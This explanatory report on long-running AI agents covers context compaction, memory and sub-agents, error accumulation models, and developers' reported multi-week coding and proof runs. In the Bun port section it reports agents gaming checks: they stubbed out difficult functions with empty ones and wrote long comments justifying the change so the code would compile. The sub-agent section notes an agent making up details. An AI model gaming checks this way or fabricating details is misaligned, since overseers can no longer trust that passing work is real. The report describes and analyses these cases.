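The choice of summariser also matters. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed within its margin of error. *CompactionRL* (2026) also reports that changing only the summariser made a large difference to final success.

Developers can train models to write better summaries. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, start from the idea that an agent should behave after compaction as it would have with the full history. They measure the difference as

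D = Σ KL( p(next token | summary) ‖ p(next token | full history) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens the agent writes after compaction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Training rewards summaries with a low D, and also pushes the agent's later actions towards what it would have done with the full history. With a four-billion-parameter model and a working limit of 32,000 tokens, this beat training on final success alone by 4.6 points on a search test and 4.3 on a coding test. The trained agents also made fewer tool calls, so better compaction can shorten a run.

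### Deleting tool results and keeping notes

A harness can also delete old tool results without summarising them. It keeps the record of each call and replaces the output with a short placeholder. This suits results that the agent can fetch again, such as the contents of a file. But the agent can't recover a search page that has since changed, or any detail it noticed but never wrote down.

Deletion interferes with caching, because changing an early part of the prompt forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. Suppose the harness removes 100,000 tokens of old results from a full window and 80,000 tokens of later material remain. Caching the later material again costs 40 cents, and each later call costs 2 cents less, so the deletion breaks even after about 20 calls. It therefore makes sense to delete rarely and in large blocks. The version Salle and colleagues tested ran only when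 it could free at least 20,000 tokens.

With notes in files, the agent decides what to save while the details are still in its context. According to an older copy of Anthropic's documentation, a model using the company's memory tool creates and edits files in a separate directory and checks them before starting a task. These notes survive any number of compactions, but they contain only what the model chose to save.

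Anthropic reports that deletion alone improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks, and by 39% together with the memory tool. In a web search test of 100 turns, deletion reduced token use by 84%. The company hasn't published the tasks, and independent results are more modest. Zeng and colleagues compared several remedies on their tasks at 128,000 tokens:

| Success (%) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
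|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programs that make the calls | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

With 75 task instances, each additional success adds 1.3 points, so the changes from compaction amount to a gain or loss of two instances. The last row is the most convincing because all three models solved at least seven more instances. Such programs keep the raw data out of the context from the start.

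Compaction lengthened DeepSeek-V3.2's runs, raising the average number of tokens it processed nearly eightfold, from 191,000 to 1,476,000. This produced only two more successes, so run length alone would have suggested a much larger gain in autonomy than the results did.

Adding a memory system can also make an agent perform worse. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), agents solve puzzles in which every earlier clue matters. Models with the full history in their context window beat versions with memory add-ons at most of the lengths tested. If an add-on retrieves only some of the clues, the agent can't complete the deduction.

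### Sub-agents and fresh starts

The main agent can give a sub-agent a written task description and get back a report. If the sub-agent makes 30 search calls and returns a 2,000-token report, the main agent's context grows by about as much as it would from a single call, and 60,000 tokens of search results stay out of it. The main agent can't check details that the report omits. The sub-agent receives only the task description, so it lacks any other context the main agent has.

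Zeng and colleagues saw the second problem when they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own agent harness, which encourages the use of sub-agents. Success at 128,000 tokens fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In some tasks the main agent started many sub-agents but did not give them the tools to read the course website. It then had to do the work itself with less context left, and sometimes made up details. This was one model in an unfamiliar environment, and harnesses differ in more than their sub-agents, so the result is stronger evidence that poor delegation can hurt performance than that using sub-agents does.

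The most drastic remedy is to end the session and start a new one with only the files and a written plan. The new agent has an empty context window and no stale results, but it has no record of the approaches the previous agent tried and rejected unless the plan lists them.

Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by restarting coding tasks with neither the history nor a summary. The agent succeeded within the remaining budget 71.9% of the time when it started from the files as they stood three quarters of the way through, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original files. Adding a summary to the partly finished files raised success to 86.1%. At the one-quarter point, a summary didn't help, as success was 64.0% with it and 66.7% without it. For coding, then, the saved files preserve much of what the agent needs to continue, and a record of past decisions becomes more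 useful as the decisions accumulate.

### Keeping the process alive for days

None of this helps if the harness itself stops, which can happen when a server crashes or its operators restart it for updates. Cloudflare's hosting documentation, *Long-running agents*, describes agents that last for weeks because the platform can shut them down and start them again. Anything the agent has written to its database survives, including its schedule and checkpoints, but variables in memory, running timers and unanswered network requests are lost.

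A checkpoint records how far the work has got. If an agent saves one after every tenth call and the server fails during call 397, the agent resumes from the state saved after call 390 and repeats the steps since then. This is harmless if those steps only searched files, but it could also send the same invoice twice. Cloudflare lets developers attach a unique key to a job so that a repeated request doesn't start the job again. Developers still have to make sure that a restarted job skips actions it has already taken.

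How an agent should wait depends on how long the wait will be. Cloudflare shuts down an idle agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds. For work that takes minutes, the agent can send a regular signal that keeps it running. For waits of hours or days, Cloudflare recommends starting the outside job, letting the agent sleep and waking it when the result arrives. A timer, an email or a message from another program can also wake it. Sleeping agents use no computing power. Anthropic charges 8 cents per session-hour for its hosted agents, and only while they are running.

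An agent can therefore exist for a month but work for very little of it. Cloudflare gives the example of an agent that is active 1% of the time, or about seven hours over 30 days. The phrase "runs for weeks" could describe that agent or one that works around the clock.

A long run can also fail because its credentials expire. Many services issue access tokens that last only minutes or hours, so an agent that pauses overnight may have lost access when it resumes. The harness can renew a token automatically if the service allows it. It should keep tokens out of the prompt, because they could end up in a summary or a log. If a renewal requires someone to confirm a login on their phone, the run pauses until they do.

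Rate limits also slow runs down. Anthropic sets limits by customer tier, and an agent that exceeds them has to wait and try again. Sub-agents make this more likely because 20 of them, each making one request every ten seconds, make 120 requests a minute.

### Outer loops

An agent may also stop because the model gives a final answer, even if the work isn't done. An outer loop checks the result and prompts the agent again if work remains. For a program with failing tests, the loop starts the agent and runs the tests when it stops. If any tests fail, the loop passes the failures to the agent and starts it again. The loop ends when all the tests pass or when it reaches a limit on attempts or spending.

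PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) traces the method to Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" technique of mid-2025, a short script that repeatedly gave an agent the same goal. By spring 2026 the method had become a product feature. OpenAI added Goals to Codex, and in May Anthropic added a `/goal` command to Claude Code, which checks after each turn whether a condition holds and continues until it does. A separate command, `/loop`, repeats a job at set intervals.

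Repetition can make an unreliable agent useful. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passed would be 97%. Real attempts are less independent, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes and later attempts start from files that earlier ones changed. PHP Architect warns that long loops drift from the goal, that an unattended loop can run up a large bill overnight, and that code can pass its tests and still be bad. Repetition works best where a program can check the result, which isn't possible for much research or writing.

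Researchers also use outer loops. In the paper-reproduction test, Salle and colleagues' harness ran each model for up to ten hours. Whenever the model stopped calling tools, the harness sent it a prompt to take the next step and a reminder that it had plenty of time left. The length of such a run depends partly on how long the harness keeps prompting the model. In products, `/goal` likewise lengthens the time between human inputs, even if the underlying model stays the same.

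### Which constraints have eased

Of the limits on long runs, cost has eased the most. The first 90 calls cost $2.91 with Opus 5.5. With caching and the same number of tokens, they would cost about $18 at the prices on the same list for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. The lower price, the million-token windows at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the new loop commands are all reasons agents may run longer in 2026, and they have little to do with how difficult a task the agents can complete.

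Frequent compaction also seems to harm newer models less than older ones. In tests by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex performed worse once a run reached about eight compactions, while GPT-5.4 still performed well after 16 or more. This may be because newer models write better summaries or because they have had more training in continuing from one, but the researchers could not tell which. Their tasks also made compaction easier to handle, because the goal never changed and the agents' progress stayed on disk.

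Losing context does more harm when an agent works with a person, because many instructions exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6% of the constraints on what to build, but 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Larger context windows postpone this loss, and a harness could avoid most of it by saving the user's instructions word for word. Evidence gathered during a long search is harder to protect, because the agent often can't tell which details it will need later.

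## How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent that could see its whole history would still make mistakes. How long a task it can finish depends on how often it makes them and whether it notices them.

### The chance of n correct steps

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task because the agent never repairs it. The chance of getting n steps right is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps at which the agent has an even chance of success:

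n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error at p = 0.99, and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point therefore makes the run ten times as long. When p is close to 1, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

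*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. On 200 single steps, a model with 99% accuracy would make about two errors and a model with 99.5% accuracy about one. That difference could easily be luck, yet the second model could work for twice as many steps before making an error.

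The same arithmetic makes a sudden lengthening hard to interpret. Suppose one developer adds 0.2 percentage points of accuracy with every release, while another halves the error rate each time:

| Release | Accuracy, +0.2 points each time | Steps at 50% | Accuracy, errors halved each time | Steps at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 69 | 99.0% | 69 |
| 2 | 99.2% | 86 | 99.5% | 138 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 115 | 99.75% | 277 |
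| 4 | 99.6% | 173 | 99.875% | 554 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 346 | 99.94% | 1,109 |

The second developer's runs double in length with every release, so their growth is fast but not accelerating. The first developer's runs grow by 25%, then 33%, 50% and 100%, which produces an upward curve on a logarithmic chart even though accuracy improved by the same amount each time. Users would still benefit from the longer runs, but such an increase is weak evidence that the model has gained a new kind of ability or that the developer's research has sped up.

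Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives too pessimistic an estimate for most tool calls. OpenAI mentioned 600 tool calls for o3. At 99% accuracy per call, the chance of getting all 600 right is about 0.2%, and a 50% chance would require fewer than one error in 860 calls. Agents can make long runs without being that accurate, because a mistyped command or a useless search seldom ruins the whole task.

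### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls with task length t as

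S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life and equals METR's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by simply carrying on.

In this model, h determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

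Later evidence fits Ord's model less well. The model predicts that 80% horizons will be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but they are four to six times shorter in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of the paper that introduced the time horizon. On its original set of tasks, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which is almost 11 times shorter. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and Opus 4.5 would have failed 6% of 27-minute tasks rather than the 20% on METR's fitted curve.

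In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. A human with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

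Under this formula, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/k), which is 0.15 when k is 0.6. A ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a k of about 0.48, between 0.6 and the human value. Yet the reanalysis found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a k similar to that of other models, which puzzled Ord. He suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

He also warned against extrapolating to high reliability. The Weibull curve and the curve METR uses fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is only a twentieth as long. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 therefore can't work out a safe task length from either curve.

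### Falling hazard or mixed tasks

A falling hazard would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail at the next step the longer it works, perhaps because the early steps show whether it has understood the problem. But the misfit could also arise if the tasks differ in difficulty and the hazard within each task is constant.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. On 27-minute tasks, it completes 54% of the hard ones and 98% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it completes almost none of the hard ones and 83% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. This hypothetical agent matches both figures METR gave for Claude Opus 4.5, even though its hazard stays constant during each task.

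Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of it. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve is compatible with a constant, falling or rising hazard within tasks. Testing more tasks of the same kind would not show which is correct.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in a single run of an equally hard two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the single task with the same chance of success will be shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, it will be longer.

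Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five frontier models in the first data release, including Claude Opus 4.5, the match came at less than twice the length, which points to a rising hazard. The evidence from the second release is less clear. The same comparison, between runs started at different times, pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five models it could cover. In a wider comparison using only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten frontier models showed a clear rise.

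The test assumes that runs of a task are independent, that the mix of difficulty stays the same as tasks get longer, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. METR's data can't confirm these assumptions. If longer tasks pose problems that are disproportionately hard for an agent, the hazard would appear to rise even if the agent never got worse during a run. Zhao's analysis is enough to reject Ord's claim that the data show a declining hazard, but it doesn't establish a rising one.

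A large gain in the 50% horizon can come with a much smaller gain at 80%, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5. Ord described the model's 50% horizon as great and its 80% horizon as only average.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant during a run, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

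All but the smallest models in Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families got the first step right almost every time. The models answered without writing out their reasoning. Even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

The tests of context length showed that long contexts reduce accuracy, but the researchers suspected that a model's own earlier errors reduce it too. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that point. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

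The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Where this happens, one mistake raises the chance of the next, and success falls faster than pⁿ.

Reasoning models didn't show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The history may also have influenced them less because they worked out each turn without seeing their earlier thinking.

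The researchers also looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. The results for reasoning models from 2025 were much higher:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% | Accuracy per step implied by pⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
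| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could complete five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4, but by the simple formula their accuracy per step differed by only 0.04 percentage points. The formula doesn't count errors that a model corrected while thinking, so the true error rates may have been higher.

Adding numbers from a list is very different from ordinary agent work, so the researchers also looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed runs from three agent tests. They estimated that something similar had happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants; 33% on WebShop, an online shopping test; and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that judging such cases is subjective.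 An agent may also repeat itself just because it has found no better approach.

Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. The checking used up the context window, and some models made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but keeping a running total is an unusual task because the agent needs nothing from older turns.

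### Exact reasoning with and without tools

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that models reach their limit much sooner on a more demanding puzzle. The model has to put a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours, writing out the list after each swap. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across 12 models, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31, with a small Qwen model at 19, Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 and o3-mini at 31.

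The researchers explain the fall with an error rate that grows during the task. For GPT-4o, they estimate the error at step i as 0.02 + 0.001 × i, or 2% at the start and 5% by step 30. The chance of d correct steps is then approximately

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²).

At depth 30 this gives 35%, and the observed accuracy was 34%. A constant 2% error rate would have given about 55%. The researchers chose the two numbers to fit these same results, so the close match doesn't independently confirm them, but it does show that a rising error rate describes the data better than a constant one.

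In another condition, the model could call a program that finds the solution. GPT-4o's accuracy then hardly depended on depth:

| Depth | Reasoning alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

The table shows accuracy declining steadily as the number of steps grows, while the conference's plain-language summary of *The Deterministic Horizon* describes a collapse past a threshold of roughly 19 to 31 steps. The solver helped at every depth, and the "horizon" is only the point where accuracy falls to 50%. Someone who required 95% accuracy from GPT-4o would reach the limit after two or three steps.

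The model also only had to call the solver and copy its answer, and the remaining failures came from formatting and transcription errors. Guo and colleagues therefore accept that the gain is an upper limit on what tools can add.

They also argue that the decline reflects a limit in the models' architecture, partly because extra training on correct solutions raised accuracy on deep puzzles by only 0.9 points. But they tried this on a single model with eight billion parameters. They did not test GPT-5, which could add more than 2,000 numbers in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. A running total is easier to track than the positions of 16 items, so the range of 19 to 31 steps should not be taken as a general limit on reasoning.

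Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models write their own tools. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, problems are unlike those in the training data.) In their test, a model has to uncover a long logical formula one term at a time. At each step, it must name the next term from the terms found so far and a new set of examples. To use the examples, it first has to calculate what the known terms contribute and cancel that out, which takes more work as the formula grows.

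In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026), every question starts from a correct list of terms, so the model's earlier mistakes can't affect the result. Accuracy without tools still fell as the list grew. Small Qwen3 models dropped towards 0.45%, the accuracy of random guessing. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate on longer lists than the Qwen3 models did, but their accuracy also declined.

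When the small models could write a program, run it and revise it up to ten times, they stayed accurate even with 127 known terms. A model with four billion parameters failed on long formulas if it had only one attempt at the program, because it needed to see what its code did and then fix it. The test is narrow, and the large models answered only a handful of questions at each setting. But it gives a more realistic picture of tool use than the ready-made solver does, because the models had to find and correct their own programming errors.

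### Catching and repairing errors

Adding repair to the simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose a check catches a share c of the errors, and the agent redoes a step whenever the check fails. The chance that a step ends with an unnoticed error is then

e = (1 − p)(1 − c) / (1 − (1 − p)c),

and the agent has an even chance of success over ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps. For an agent with 99% accuracy per step:

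| Errors caught | Unnoticed errors per step | Steps at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 |
| Half | 0.5% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 687 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,862 |

A check that catches nine errors in ten makes the run about ten times as long, the same gain as raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. At 99% accuracy, the agent has to redo only about one step in a hundred. A developer could therefore make runs much longer with the same model by giving agents better tests.

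In this example, the rate of unnoticed errors is constant even if the agent repairs 99% of its mistakes. A constant hazard means only that the chance of an unrepaired error stays the same. This weakens Ord's early inference that the roughly constant hazard was a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Software gives an agent many such checks. A compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and tests show whether a program behaves as expected. In the subscription bug fix, the agent changed a second file because a test still failed after its first edit. Under the pⁿ model, that incomplete first edit would have made the whole task fail.

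A check can only catch the errors it covers. The subscription test, for example, could not have shown that the agent had chosen 28 February when the company wanted 1 March. If the agent writes the tests itself, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. Even when a check catches a mistake, the agent may be unable to undo it. It can restore a file, but it can't take back an email to a customer.

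METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared about 30 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with a similar number by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the earlier one tended to repeat failed actions. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to find the relevant information themselves. A market report, for example, has no test suite, so a wrong figure on page 3 can affect everything that follows without producing an error message.

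Agents can thus keep going longest when a machine can check the result, and much of the evidence on task length comes from such work. Ord noted that a script could score every task in METR's original set. An agent doesn't necessarily have access to the script, but on such tasks it can often test its own work as it goes. Growth measured on these tasks may not carry over to work that only a person can judge.

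## The longest runs that developers report

Nearly all the longest runs that developers have announced produced software or machine-checked mathematics. In 2025, developers announced runs lasting hours. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 had worked for over seven hours, according to tdko, a pseudonymous forum user who follows METR's results. In September, the company claimed 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

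By early 2026, the longest runs that developers reported lasted weeks. Cursor's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that wrote a web browser in close to a week and a rewrite of part of Cursor's own code that took more than three weeks. In February, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) listed customers' runs of 25, 30 and 36 hours and quoted a user with a 52-hour task. The same month, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reported a two-week project at Anthropic. Two 11-day projects followed, one described in Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) and the other in a timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

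Other companies have given fewer details. AI Council's *When Your AI Agent Runs for 16 Days Straight* (2026), the abstract of a talk, claims a 16-day run for the software company Factory. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the advertising agency Monks spoke of runs of 36 to 48 hours. A dash in the table means that the account in the last column doesn't give that detail.

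| Date of run | Work | Duration | Agents | Human involvement | How the output was checked | Cost | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, task — | Over 7 hours | — | — | — | — | Anthropic, according to tdko |
| By September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, task — | 30 hours | — | — | — | — | Anthropic, according to tdko |
| By January 2026 | Web browser | Close to a week | Hundreds at once | None during the run | A "judge" agent after each cycle | Trillions of tokens | Cursor |
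| By January 2026 | Rewrite of Cursor's interface code | Over 3 weeks | — | — | — | — | Cursor |
| By February 2026 | C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | Researcher wrote and revised the tests | Test suites, comparison with an existing compiler | Just under $20,000 | Carlini |
| By February 2026 | Customers' coding tasks | 25–52 hours | Several per task | User approved the plan | Agents checked each other, users merged the code | — | Cursor |
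| May 2026 | Port of Bun to Rust | 11 days | Up to 64 | One engineer watched and corrected the process | Over a million test assertions, two reviewing agents per change | About $165,000 | Sumner |
| August 2026 | Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens | Occasional comments on priorities | Proof-checking software | About 6 billion output tokens | Anthropic |
| 2026 | Software development at Factory | 16 days | One coordinator and its workers | — | Validation at each milestone | — | AI Council |
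| 2026 | Monks' own software | 36–48 hours | — | Staff wrote the requirements | Tests against the requirements | — | Digiday |

### A C compiler from 16 agents

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. It had to be written from scratch in the language Rust and be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He specified parts of the design and left the rest to 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which had no internet access.

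Each agent had its own copy of the code and ran in an outer loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. No agent coordinated the others. To claim a job, an agent created a text file named after the job, and if two agents tried to claim the same one, the version-control system made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code and deleted the file. Its next session began with an empty context window, so it had to use progress notes to work out where the project stood.

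The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $10 each on average. Sixteen agents working around the clock for two weeks would put in 5,376 hours, so the average session lasted at most about 2.7 hours. Each agent repeatedly started afresh, but the work continued for two weeks because the files persisted between sessions.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. At first the agents could each take a different failing test from the compiler test suites. Once 99% of those passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The agents could not divide the work this way when compiling the Linux kernel, because it is one enormous task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so running 16 agents achieved no more than running one.

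He split the task by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the program recompiled some files from that share with GCC to narrow down the fault. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

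Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", which is fair if it means that nobody answered their questions or wrote their code. But he devised the GCC comparison when they got stuck. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built an automated pipeline to block such changes. Agents would also spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so he added a quick mode that runs only 1% or 10% of the tests.

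The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. For one of them, it still needs GCC for an early stage of start-up, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still buggy. Even with every optimisation on, its programs run less efficiently than GCC's with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation".

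Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This sequence is better evidence of progress than the two-week duration, because every model had the same task. Carlini didn't report whether the harness and budget also stayed the same, which weakens the comparison.

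### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Sumner, who created Bun, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

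He began by discussing the work with Claude for about three hours, which produced a written guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows and were told only to find problems. At the peak, four groups of 16 agents ran at once.

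The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of the resulting code compiled. Agents spent about 12 more hours on compiler errors, which Sumner puts at about 16,000. Then they got basic commands to work. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the new version. When the full suite first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23, and after another day and a half everything passed on Linux.

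Sumner watched the work on most of the 11 days, reading output and changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, agents were disrupting one another's work with certain version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get code to compile, and added long comments to justify it. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

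He merged the port once every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. On Linux alone the suite made 1,386,826 checks. The port still introduced 19 known bugs in features that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. In another, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a debugging check. Unlike Zig, Rust removes such lines from the release version, so the feature worked in testing but failed for users.

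The port also fixed 128 bugs in the old version. Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code in July and found an unreleased version of Bun inside, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already shipping the port. So the result was good enough for real use, but the 11 days don't include the repairs, 11 rounds of security review and further testing that came after the merge.

### Cursor's browser and Fermat's Last Theorem

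The quality of the checking differs greatly among the other long projects. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that for the browser, some of Cursor's agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The number of agents is uncertain, as Cursor wrote of hundreds running at once, while the title of Willison's interview with the browser's engineer (2026) includes the phrase "thousands of parallel agents".

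Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the agents had run for a week without human intervention and that the browser they built "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Willison found that the browser displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from wrongly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign (post copied on Conffab, 2026). He was still impressed, because he had expected to wait until 2029 for a browser written mostly by AI. An article summarised in Feedbagel's *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* criticises Cursor for implying success without enough evidence. The agents may well have run for a week, but the browser they produced only partly worked.

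The Fermat project had much stricter checks. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in enough detail for a program, in this case the proof assistant Lean, to verify every step. Claude followed a known version of the argument, so the work produced no new mathematics. Humans wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote none of the proof.

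The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform whose designers include members of the Columbia University laboratory DAPLab (2026). It arranges the proof as a graph in which each theorem depends on simpler ones. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming the simpler ones are true, while other agents prove those. Agents also reviewed statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement, and another agent caught the error by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

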